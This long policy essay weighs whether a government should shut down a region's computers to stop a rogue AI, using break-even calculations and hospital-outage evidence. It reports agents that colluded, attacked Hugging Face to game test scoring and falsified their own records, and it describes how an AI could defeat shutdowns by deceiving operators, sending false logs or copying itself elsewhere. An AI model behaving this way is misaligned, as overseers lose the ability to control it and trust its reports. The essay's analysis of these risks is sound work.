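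They add that nobody can tell who is good at judging rare disasters. A common scoring method penalizes forecasters by the square of their error. If someone gives a 1 percent chance to an event whose true chance is 1 in 10,000, and it doesn't happen, the penalty is 0.0001. Giving the correct figure would improve the score by less than 0.0001, far less than the effect of ordinary luck on other questions. A forecaster could therefore overstate the chance of every rare disaster a hundredfold and still have an excellent record.

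They argue on political grounds that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that would be worth having even if the risk turned out to be negligible. Local backups for hospital records meet this standard, while a shutdown that kills 100 patients falls far short of it.

*The AI Risk Spectrum*, by contrast, treats experts' subjective estimates as important inputs to policy, while conceding that nobody has access to an objective probability. Numbers at least make disagreement visible. If State A's advisers both called the catastrophe "unlikely", the minister might not discover that one meant a risk ten thousand times larger than the other did.

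If State A accepts the expected-value reasoning behind the break-even formula and leaves the region running when everyone's life might be at stake, it is acting as if the chance were below 1 in 16 million, even if it declines to name a number. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that State A should not accept that reasoning, and someone who requires proof of an imminent danger would agree.

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave only a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year. This supports the claim that skill at ordinary forecasting may not carry over to AI. But the superforecasters underestimated AI's progress, so their error doesn't support the suspicion that forecasters exaggerate.

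The objection is most convincing against estimates that cover a whole century. In a single incident, investigators can find out what the AI has done, which machines it has reached and whether anyone can still suspend it, though they would have to guess how the incident will end.

### How small an estimate can be

A skeptic might accept all this and conclude that the risk is practically zero. The reply that Bostrom borrowed, that the analysis itself may be wrong, comes from *Probing the Improbable* (2010) by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. They write it as a formula. If X is the catastrophe and A is the event that the argument about it is sound, then

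P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

When an expert gives a tiny probability of catastrophe, the figure usually assumes that the expert's argument is sound. It leaves out the chance that the argument is wrong and a catastrophe happens. Experts do make serious mistakes. The designers of the American hydrogen bomb tested at Bikini Atoll in March 1954 expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing.

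Suppose an adviser puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, but the chance is 1 in 1,000 if his reasoning is unsound. To keep the overall figure near one in a million, he has to be at least 99.9 percent sure of his reasoning. Few people can claim that much certainty about a kind of system that has existed for a few years. If he is 99 percent sure, the overall chance is about 1 in 90,000.

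The same limit applies to extreme pessimism. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent even when the argument for it is wrong, someone who puts the overall chance at 99.9 percent can allow only about a 1 in 900 chance that the argument is wrong. A small chance of error barely changes an estimate of 1 percent, however.

However, the formula doesn't give a value for P(X given not A), the probability of X if the best available argument fails. Estimating it requires the kind of judgment that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

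### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators into OpenAI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

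The agents' motive is the most interesting finding for anyone estimating the chance of catastrophe. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so they could get a passing grade on tasks that many of them had found impossible. They recognized that the attack was outside their assignment and joined anyway. Their behavior can be explained without a wish to harm people or take power, but it shows that hundreds of agents can cooperate for days on something their developer never wanted.

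The agents also tried to falsify records of their own actions. They succeeded in about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined, though only in small trials. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model.

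METR reports that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12. An AI that stops when its run ends is much easier to deal with than one that has set itself up elsewhere. The attack was not a loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it. But according to Greenblatt, OpenAI has said that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued past July 13.

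The investigators did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how far the agents got into the systems they attacked. They had so much material that they relied on AI agents, which they call often unreliable, to analyze it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a full inquiry should find out, including whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. State A would want to know that, but METR says a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

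*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one investigator in Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot and perhaps the last. That seems reasonable if the attack is treated as evidence about AI in general. Someone who had thought agents would never coordinate against their instructions should now think an eventual catastrophe more likely. The attack is much weaker evidence about the chance that any particular incident will kill a million people, because no deaths have been reported from it.

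### Tests of what AI systems can do

OpenAI didn't intend its agents to attack real systems in July, but Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately tests models' hacking abilities in simulated company networks. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest network so far, which has strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title took over the network in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. No model had completed even the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

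*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The institute's chief executive said his staff had expected the network to hold out much longer. OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for cyber capability, and the institute said its results support that rating.

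The conditions favored the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The security company Irregular uses real software and hardware as targets. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39 percent of the company's hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category.

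The *International AI Safety Report 2026* named capability, propensity and opportunity as the three conditions for losing control of an AI. The tests provide strong evidence that the cyber part of the capability now exists. On propensity, the AI Security Institute announced in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Opportunity depends on who runs the models and how carefully they run them.

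The tests make it more plausible that an AI could get into State B's hospital networks, but they don't show what would happen over the following month. They also don't establish that an uncontrolled AI could go from breaking into networks to killing people on a huge scale. To do that, it would also have to keep computers running while people tried to stop it, and cause harm outside computers or through the systems people depend on.

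### False alarms

State A must also decide whether the alarm is real. Suppose 1 in 1,000 suspected cases is real, and a test flags 90 percent of real cases and 5 percent of the others. Out of 100,000 suspected cases, the test would flag 90 of the 100 real ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. About 1.8 percent of flagged cases would be real, so a government that acted on every flag would order about 55 needless shutdowns for each warranted one.

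The result looks surprising because the test seems accurate. A flag multiplies the odds that a case is real by 18 (90 divided by 5), but the odds started at 1 to 999. Nearly all the alarms are false even though everyone here is honest, whereas the earlier calculation about pretexts assumed that officials might be dishonest.

If every shutdown kills 100 people, these 55 or so needless shutdowns and the single warranted one kill about 5,650. Suppose a real case would kill one million people if it became a catastrophe, and a shutdown cuts that risk by a fifth. Acting on every flag then saves more lives than it takes only if a real case, left alone, has at least a 3 percent chance of becoming a catastrophe. For a catastrophe that would kill everyone, the required chance is below 1 in 250,000, so even this many false alarms would not by themselves rule out shutdowns.

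A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. If it is equally accurate, about 25 percent of the cases flagged by both tests would be real, leaving about three needless shutdowns for each warranted one. But requiring both tests to flag a case would miss 19 percent of real cases instead of 10 percent, and State A would lose time.

An AI could cause two tests to fail together. If both rely on the same logs and the AI has falsified them, the second test adds no information. Falsified logs also hide the most capable systems best, so a test may catch 90 percent of real cases overall but far fewer of the ones that matter most.

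The attacker may turn out to be human rather than an AI. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need, because other countries' responses would depend on who it was. If the attacker in State B were a foreign intelligence service using ordinary software, disabling the region might kill 100 people and leave the attacker free to continue from elsewhere.

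### Why a shutdown may fail

A shutdown might not work even if the alarm is correct. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University report on the United States, ranks the possible responses from the most precise to the bluntest.

| Response | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer or company using the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
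| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The AI holds credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Network companies and internet exchanges | Many private firms must act, one missed path is enough to defeat them, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
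| 6. Cut power from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Suspending the AI's accounts is on the second rung, and disabling State B's region would use the fourth, fifth or sixth. The higher rungs are less targeted but no more reliable. Colgan and colleagues conclude that American officials could not currently cut an AI's power fast enough by lawful means, and they cite two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power.

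If each of six attempts to stop an AI had an even chance of failing, and the failures were independent, all six would fail only 1 time in 64. But Colgan and colleagues argue that the same AI may cause several failures at once, by deceiving the people who would order a shutdown, taking over the computers that would carry it out, or sending its operators false logs. In the worst case, one successful deception defeats all six attempts, and the chance that they all fail is much closer to one in two.

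They think a power cut makes most sense against a moderately dangerous system on machines that officials can identify. If an AI can restart elsewhere faster than officials can find it, cutting power is unlikely to work. Running a model also takes much less computing power than training one, so an AI could run in more places than the few sites that could have trained it. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) judge controls inside data centers, such as switches that disable the chips, to be technically ready, but rate the means of monitoring or restricting consumer computers among the least ready of the tools governments would need. State A could probably stop the copies in the region long before it could find one on somebody's desktop computer.

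The chance that a shutdown removes the danger can therefore be estimated by multiplying the chances of three necessary conditions, each estimated assuming the ones before it are met. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that State A has identified the right region, an 80 percent chance that the machines go off and stay off, and a 50 percent chance that no working copy exists elsewhere. The shutdown then has a 20 percent chance of removing the danger, as in the worked example. If the AI has had a week to spread and the chance that no copy exists elsewhere is only 1 percent, the result falls to 0.4 percent. If officials act early and each chance is 90 percent, it is about 73 percent.

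This may slightly understate the benefit of a shutdown, because a shutdown that misses a copy of the AI might still slow it and give defenders time to find the rest. A shutdown could also backfire if the region it takes offline runs the tools that defenders are using against the AI.

### Measures with global reach

If a regional shutdown fails because the AI has spread, a government might consider larger measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, examines three that the United States might conceivably take alone and at short notice.

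The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse might take about 150 detonations. Ordinary buildings could shield many of the computers inside, while the pulse might well cripple power grids. The detonations would probably look like a first strike to other nuclear powers. The measure would make sense only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight the AI, and Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the necessary conditions would hold.

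Shutting down the global internet would do less physical damage, but there is no obvious way to do it. The network has more than a thousand exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables and many private links, mostly outside American control. A government could try to disrupt the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, but that system exists for people's convenience, and a capable AI might use the numbers directly. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it from every infected machine without the internet to coordinate them.

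The third option is to use programs that either compete with the AI for computing power or find and delete its copies. Vermeer considers this relatively more promising, and it would do the least collateral harm. But such tools are speculative, and a program autonomous enough to defeat an uncontrolled AI might itself escape control.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has already spread around the world, so governments should plan together in advance and prioritize prevention. He deliberately excludes local measures, such as cutting power to a data center, and suggests that they would probably work better when officials can identify their targets. His study therefore supports acting before an AI spreads, but it offers little reason to reject disabling one region. The British government has raised a related concern that a national switch would achieve little.

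These measures compare badly under the formula. If an internet shutdown killed one million people and cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 percent, then even for a catastrophe that would kill everyone, the probability would have to be at least 1 in 80 for the shutdown to prevent as many expected deaths as it caused.

### What the ranges imply

The forecasts give a rough range for the chance of catastrophe in a single incident. The figures for 2050 in the expert panel's table range from 1 to 5 percent. If, as before, half of that risk comes from incidents in which a government could consider a shutdown, and there are between 10 and 1,000 of them, the average chance per incident is between 1 in 400 and 1 in 200,000. The number of incidents is a guess, and it affects the result more than whether AI progress is slow or rapid.

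The next table gives the break-even probability for a shutdown that kills 100 people, at three values of the risk reduction. The middle column uses 800 million deaths, about a tenth of the world's population, because that is roughly the smallest catastrophe the panel was asked to consider.

| Risk reduction | Catastrophe kills 1 million | Kills 800 million | Kills 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% (early, well aimed) | 1 in 7,300 | 1 in 5.8 million | 1 in 58 million |
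| 20% (worked example) | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1.6 million | 1 in 16 million |
| 0.4% (copies probably elsewhere) | 1 in 40 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 320,000 |

For a catastrophe that kills 800 million, every probability from 1 in 400 to 1 in 200,000 is above the break-even probability if the shutdown cuts the risk by a fifth, so State A would reach the same answer whichever one it chose. If the shutdown cuts the risk by only 0.4 percent, the break-even probability falls inside the range, and the answer depends on which probability State A chooses. These probabilities already include the chance that the alarm is false, so State A should not discount them for it again.

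The panel's figures don't cover a catastrophe that kills one million. A catastrophe that kills one million or more must be at least as likely as one that kills 800 million or more, but nobody on the panel estimated how much more likely. If the panel's range also applied to the smaller catastrophe, a shutdown that cut the risk by a fifth would be justified at the top of that range but not at the bottom, and a shutdown that cut it by 0.4 percent would not be justified anywhere in the range.

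The choice between a full shutdown and suspending the AI's accounts is closer. The shutdown kills 95 more people and removes another 5 percent of the original risk, so with 800 million lives at stake, the two options break even when the probability of catastrophe is about 1 in 420,000. Every probability in the range is still higher than that. But if the AI can act only through those accounts and suspending them removes nearly all the risk that a shutdown could, the shutdown would kill 95 more people for almost no further reduction in risk. Investigators with a few hours might learn more by looking for copies of the AI outside the region than by trying to refine the probability of catastrophe.

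## How much harm an outage does to hospitals and payments

The 100 deaths and the probabilities in the worked example are all invented, but the number of deaths is easier to replace with an estimate based on past outages. Hospitals have lost access to their computers many times, and researchers have estimated how many patients died in one kind of outage.

### Ransomware attacks on American hospitals

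Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organization's files until the organization pays the attacker. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay linked ransomware attacks on 148 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021 to billing records from Medicare, the public insurance program that mainly covers people over 65. They could not assume that the attacks harmed patients, because American hospitals provide a lot of treatment that does not make patients healthier, and losing some of it for a week might hurt nobody.

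Hannah Neprash told the podcast Tradeoffs (2023) that she got the idea from an earlier episode, in which a ransom negotiator said nobody could predict where an attack would hit. A hospital that doesn't see an attack coming can't send its sickest patients elsewhere first, so chance determines which patients are there that day.

The team compared patients who were in the hospital when an attack began with patients who had gone home or died there during the previous five weeks. People still in the hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have already left, so this comparison alone would exaggerate the harm. The team therefore made the same comparison at similar hospitals that had not been attacked, in a different area of the same state, and subtracted that difference from the one at the attacked hospitals.

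At hospitals hit by ransomware, the in-hospital death rate rose by 1.27 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval about 0.4 to 2.1), from a usual rate of about 3.7 percent. The increase was 1.40 points when the comparison group was hospitals attacked later. According to the published abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), the relative increase was 34 to 38 percent, and the number of patients treated fell by 17 to 24 percent in the first week and recovered within three weeks.

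The result is less certain than the published figures suggest. In the working-paper version of *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay put the main increase at 0.77 points, which narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. They also found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days. Some of the patients who died in the hospital might otherwise have died soon after leaving it, in which case the attack changed only where they died or hastened their deaths by a few weeks at most. Or the extra deaths may be real but hard to detect among all the other deaths in a month. The first explanation would make the true harm much smaller.

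Individual attacks also differ widely from the average. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* reports that about a quarter of ransomware attacks on hospitals did not affect care. McGlave and colleagues found an increase of 1.28 to 1.87 points for the 31 attacks in which news reports described diverted ambulances or delayed care. The increase for Black patients was about 2.2 points.

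The estimated death toll is surprisingly small. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites the Neprash team's estimate that cyberattacks on hospitals killed 69 to 76 Medicare patients over six years, or about one for every two hospitals attacked. The estimate leaves out younger patients and older people with private Medicare plans.

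### The British evidence

In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected 34 hospital trusts in England's National Health Service in a single day. This was closer to a regional shutdown than an attack on one hospital, because many trusts lost their systems at once. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that the infected trusts admitted 6 percent fewer patients and canceled about 13,500 outpatient appointments, but it found no increase in deaths.

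WannaCry is only weak evidence that such outages are safe. A security researcher found a way to stop the software from spreading that same evening. Ghafur and colleagues also counted only deaths in emergency departments, so a patient who died on a ward three days later would not appear in their figures. England has just over 300 such emergency department deaths a week, and they call mortality a crude measure of harm.

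The WannaCry attack probably doesn't explain the apparently opposite result in *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, a different study of English hospitals. The paper reports that the trusts WannaCry affected scored about 7 points worse on a standardized mortality index for 2017. If 100 is the average on that index, as is usual, deaths in the week of the attack would have had to more than quadruple to produce such a difference over a whole year. A more likely explanation is that hospitals with neglected computers had other problems too.

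### How patients die when the computers fail

Most patients in a hospital without records are in no immediate danger, because staff can still examine them and write on paper. The danger lies in particular failures, and Straw and colleagues collected 316 examples from 59 studies and from posts on Reddit. (Nobody has verified the Reddit posts, which supplied more than half of the examples.)

Without records, doctors may not know which drugs a patient takes or which ones would harm her. If staff miss an allergy when they admit a patient, they are unlikely to catch it later on the ward. Some cancer doctors had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory. Intensive care is especially vulnerable to outages because its staff rely on computers to calculate doses and detect when a patient is getting worse.

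Laboratory failures delay diagnosis and treatment. A hospital worker on Reddit described four-hour delays for troponin blood tests, which help detect heart attacks. If the blood bank's systems are down, surgeons may not get matched blood in time for someone who is bleeding heavily. One laboratory often serves several hospitals, so its failure can affect all of them. *What are the implications for patient safety and experience* describes a 2016 failure, not caused by an attack, in which two large English teaching hospitals could not exchange results electronically for three weeks.

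*Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use* cites a comparison which found that surgical patients spent 10 percent longer in the operating room and 4 percent longer recovering in the hospital if the records system went down during their care.

A hospital that can't cope may also turn ambulances away. In May 2021 ransomware disabled four hospitals in San Diego for about four weeks. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, studied two nearby emergency departments. Ambulance arrivals there rose 35 percent, the typical wait for a treatment space went from 21 minutes to 31, and the number of patients who left untreated more than doubled. Stroke patients still got their brain scans as quickly as before.

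The results look far worse for cardiac arrest. Straw and colleagues cite research on hospitals near one that was attacked, where the share of patients who survived an arrest with good brain function fell from 40 percent to 4.5 percent. A drop that large probably reflects a small number of patients. Even if it is accurate, it adds little to the total. Among ten million people, ambulance crews might treat 60 cardiac arrests in 72 hours, and about six of those patients would normally survive, so the outage would cause about six additional deaths if none of them did.

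Hospitals near those attacked mostly coped. McGlave and colleagues found that they took in nearly all the emergency patients who would otherwise have gone to the attacked hospitals, and Neprash and colleagues found no detectable rise in deaths at the nearby hospitals. These findings are reassuring about an attack on one hospital, but a shutdown that disabled all 60 hospitals in State B's region would leave far fewer places to send patients.

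### Outages that last hours and outages that last weeks

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers, including those of airlines and banks. Researchers who were already scanning hospitals' internet addresses saw services go offline. According to *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, or 34 percent, lost at least one service. Of the roughly 550 services with a known recovery time, 58 percent came back within six hours and 8 percent took more than two days.

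This event comes closest to many hospitals and banks failing together. But a scan can detect only that a server has stopped responding, so the study doesn't estimate deaths. Most of the outages were also far shorter than the 72 hours in the example.

At first, each additional hour of an outage probably does more harm than the one before. On the first morning, nurses remember their patients and many test results are already in. By the third day, staff have changed shifts several times, many of the patients arrived after the records went down, and paper requests have piled up in the laboratory. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* describes a Swedish county of 457,000 people that lost access to its records for several days. There was no clear timetable for repair, so staff could not tell whether to wait for the system or reorganize without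 it.

The recovery in patient numbers after ransomware attacks suggests that hospitals adapt over weeks. Researchers know little about how the harm changes from day to day before then. Neprash and colleagues grouped patients by how many days of an attack they spent in the hospital, but patients who stay for a week are sicker than most, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of one more day without computers.

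### When payments fail

Failures of payment systems are common too, and in the best-known recent cases most people had some other way to pay.

| Outage | What failed | How long | What people used instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers, Canada, July 2022 | Phone and internet service for more than 12 million customers, and the Interac debit network nationwide | About a day for most customers | Cash, or credit cards where the shop still had a connection |
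| Amazon, northern Virginia, October 2025 | Apps such as Venmo and Coinbase, and some British banks' online services | About 15 hours | Cash and physical cards |
| Amazon, UAE and Bahrain, March 2026 | Banking and payment services, including Alaan, Hubpay and SadaPay | Weeks for some customers; part of the equipment never came back | Copies in other regions; SadaPay's cards still worked |

Rogers is one of Canada's largest telephone and internet companies. During an upgrade its engineers removed a filter that limited how much routing information reached the core of the network, which then collapsed. Interac, which runs the country's debit payments, depended on Rogers, so even customers of other telephone companies could not pay by debit. Interac later said it would add another supplier.

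The more serious harm was that many Rogers customers could not reach 911, because their phones stayed attached to Rogers towers that still had a signal but no working network behind them. If the towers had also stopped transmitting, the phones could have used a competitor's network to make the call. A government that cuts off only part of a network could accidentally cause the same problem.

Amazon's October 2025 outage began with an error in the system that manages internet addresses for one of its databases. Engineers repaired the database in about three hours, but other services depended on it, and customers struggled to start new machines for hours afterward. Full recovery took about 15 hours. The outage disrupted British hospitals, though nobody seems to have linked a death to that disruption.

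The Gulf strikes caused the longest disruption. The drones damaged buildings and power supplies, and water from firefighting ruined more equipment. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Lebanon, lists the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay and the delivery and taxi service Careem among the businesses affected. Attacks in March and April hit Bahrain again.

In September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of its three UAE zones, and its Bahrain region remained offline (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). The damage in Bahrain was more than even services spread over several zones could withstand (InfoQ, *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones*, 2026). Customers had to move their work to other regions (Hindustan Times, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one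 UAE data zone*, 2026), and those without a copy elsewhere had no data to move.

There is no good count of the harm these events did to people. SMEX finds the effect of the Gulf strikes on daily life hard to assess, partly because much of the information about data centers is commercial or environmental. Most of the known losses are sales, wages and time, though people without cash may have gone without food or medicine.

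Even a tiny risk of death per person would matter when an outage affects so many people. If three days without card payments killed one person in 100,000, a country of ten million would lose 100 people, the same number assumed in the example for the whole shutdown. There is no evidence from past outages of a risk that high, but nobody has looked closely enough to rule it out.

### How a deliberate shutdown differs

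A government that orders a shutdown can schedule it and warn hospitals in advance, which isn't possible with an accident or a criminal attack. With a few hours' notice, a hospital could print its medication lists, postpone operations, and bring in extra staff. There is little evidence that this helps. *No paper, but the same routines*, an older study of two Norwegian hospitals, reports that most outages were planned, that departments could prepare for those, and that none of the doctors interviewed had seen an outage harm a patient. But the unplanned outages lasted an hour at most, so they can't show how much difference a warning would make in a three-day outage.

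The cloud company might also leave the hospitals' machines running and switch off everything else. This works only if the AI has not reached those machines and the company knows which ones they are. Identifying them can be hard because hospitals often buy their records system from a software firm, and the account is then in that firm's name.

Despite these advantages, a deliberate shutdown may last longer than an ordinary failure, because engineers would have to make sure that no copy of the AI remained on the machines or in the backups before restoring service. In the October 2025 outage, a three-hour fault took 15 hours to clear even though the equipment was intact and nobody was trying to obstruct the repair. The 72 hours in the example are therefore better read as a minimum.

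The harm also depends on how State A causes the outage. If it cuts the power or the network, the hospitals' data should survive. If it destroys the equipment, records with no copy elsewhere are permanently lost, as happened to some of Amazon's customers in the Gulf. Data centers have plans for natural disasters, but UNIDIR points out that they were not designed to survive military attack.

### Losing AI services

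A shutdown would also take away AI that organizations use every day. In *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) warns that cutting off models could disrupt daily operations around the world and that organizations need a plan for it. They may have very little time to carry out that plan, as users of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 found in June.

The harm from an outage depends on what people can still do without the AI. A doctor who uses it to draft her notes can write them herself, more slowly. A payment company that uses it to detect fraud is in a harder position, because it must either refuse many honest customers or let more thieves through. Organizations that no longer employ the people who used to do the work are in the worst position.

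This harm also counts against some of the milder measures. Withdrawing one model everywhere would leave hospital records untouched, but it would affect every organization that relies on that model, including many far from State B. The ransomware study ends in 2021, when hospitals used much less AI than they do now, so its estimates may understate the harm a similar outage would do today.

### Replacing the 100 deaths

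State B's 60 hospitals serve ten million people and have 20,000 inpatients on the day of the shutdown. These figures allow a rough estimate of the deaths, in five steps.

The first is how many patients are in hospitals that lose their records. The middle and high estimates count all 20,000 patients. The low estimate assumes half are in hospitals with usable copies on site.

The second is how many patients would die anyway. About 3.7 percent of the Medicare patients in the ransomware study died, but the study's patients were mostly over 65. For hospital patients of all ages in the United States, the rate is closer to 2 percent, or 400 deaths among 20,000 patients.

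The third is how much the outage raises that number. An increase of 1.27 percentage points on a base of 3.7 percent is a relative increase of about 34 percent, and the ends of the confidence interval correspond to 11 and 57 percent. The 57 percent figure is close to what McGlave and colleagues found for the most disruptive attacks. Using these percentages for younger patients assumes that the outage affects them similarly. The percentages need little adjustment for duration, because a typical patient stays about five days, so most patients in the study were in the hospital for only a few days of an attack.

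The fourth is people who fall ill during the outage. If patients stay five days on average, the hospitals admit about 4,000 a day, or 12,000 in 72 hours. McGlave and colleagues estimated that deaths among patients who arrived in the first week of an attack rose by about 13 percent. The low estimate applies if ambulances can take new patients to hospitals that still have their records, and the high one applies if new patients fare as badly as those already there.

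The last is an allowance for so many hospitals failing at the same time. No study has measured the effect of this, so doubling the high estimate is a guess.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatients in hospitals that lose their records | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Deaths expected without an outage | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Increase due to the outage | 11% | 34% | 57% |
| Extra deaths among these inpatients | 22 | 136 | 228 |
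| Extra deaths among 12,000 new patients | 0 | 31 | 137 |
| Allowance for hospitals failing together | None | None | Doubled |
| Total, rounded | 20 | 170 | 700 |

A reasonable replacement for the 100 deaths is therefore about 170, with a range from 20 to 700. The assumed figure was not far off, but someone who trusts the working paper's 30-day results could defend a number near zero. The estimate also depends on hospital size. State B's hospitals are large, with more than 300 inpatients each. If they averaged 100, the middle estimate would fall to about 50.

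Under the middle column's assumptions, each extra day of shutdown would kill about 10 more of the patients who arrive that day, so another two weeks would nearly double the total. None of the three estimates includes deaths from the loss of payments or of AI services. Their largest gap is that they leave out how these losses combine. Pharmacies might be unable to read prescriptions just when their customers can't pay, and nurses might be unable to buy fuel to get to work just when hospitals need extra staff.

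If a catastrophe would kill one million people and a shutdown would remove a fifth of the danger, the break-even probability depends on how many hospital deaths the shutdown causes. It is 1 in 10,000 for 20 deaths, about 1 in 1,200 for 170, and about 1 in 290 for 700. The rough range for the chance of catastrophe in a single incident ran from 1 in 400 to 1 in 200,000. If that range applied here, a shutdown that caused 170 deaths would be justified only near the top of the range, and one that caused 700 would not be justified anywhere in it. For a catastrophe that would kill 800 million people, the break-even probability is about 1 in 230,000 even with 700 hospital deaths, which is just below the bottom of the range. The uncertainty about hospital deaths can therefore change the decision if the catastrophe would kill a million people, but it hardly matters if the catastrophe would kill hundreds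 of millions.

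## Who judges, and by what rules

Someone in State A has to decide whether to plan for 20 hospital deaths or 700, and whether the chance of catastrophe is nearer 1 in 400 or 1 in 200,000. Ministers can choose the figures that support what they already prefer, whether they want the shutdown or oppose it for fear of blame. Rules written beforehand might restrain them, as long as a government could still act on a real threat. In 2026 politicians in the United States, Britain and California argued about shutdown powers of this kind, and researchers have drafted a treaty.

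### What would trigger an American order

The most detailed rules are in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on July 23. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, because otherwise it would lapse and have to be reintroduced. Lieu would be well placed to do that, since Democrats take control of the House in January and have elected him to their fourth-highest post there.

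The bill covers a company that operates an AI system built with more than $100 million of computing, offers it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security could give such a company an emergency order after determining that one of four things had happened:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
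- It did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least 10 people or did $100 million of economic damage.
- It hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by getting access to its own weights without permission.

The evidence would only have to show that something had already happened, which investigators can check, so the Secretary would not have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. But the fourth trigger is very loose. An AI sales agent that gave customers unauthorized discounts to improve its figures might meet it, even though people could easily switch the agent off. That would not be a loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term.

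The triggers may also be too narrow, because they exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack on Hugging Face began inside such a test and used a model that OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The company's lawyer would then reply that the attack still fell under "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The Secretary could change by rule which companies and systems the law covers, but not what counts as an incident, so Congress would have to settle this.

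The order also goes only to the company that operates the AI, a limit that matters more for State A. If the AI has copied itself onto rented machines in State B, that company may be unable to stop it, and the bill doesn't cover a cloud provider that only rents out the machines. The bill therefore applies mainly before State A's dilemma arises, when a developer can still switch off its own model.

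### Proportionate to the incident

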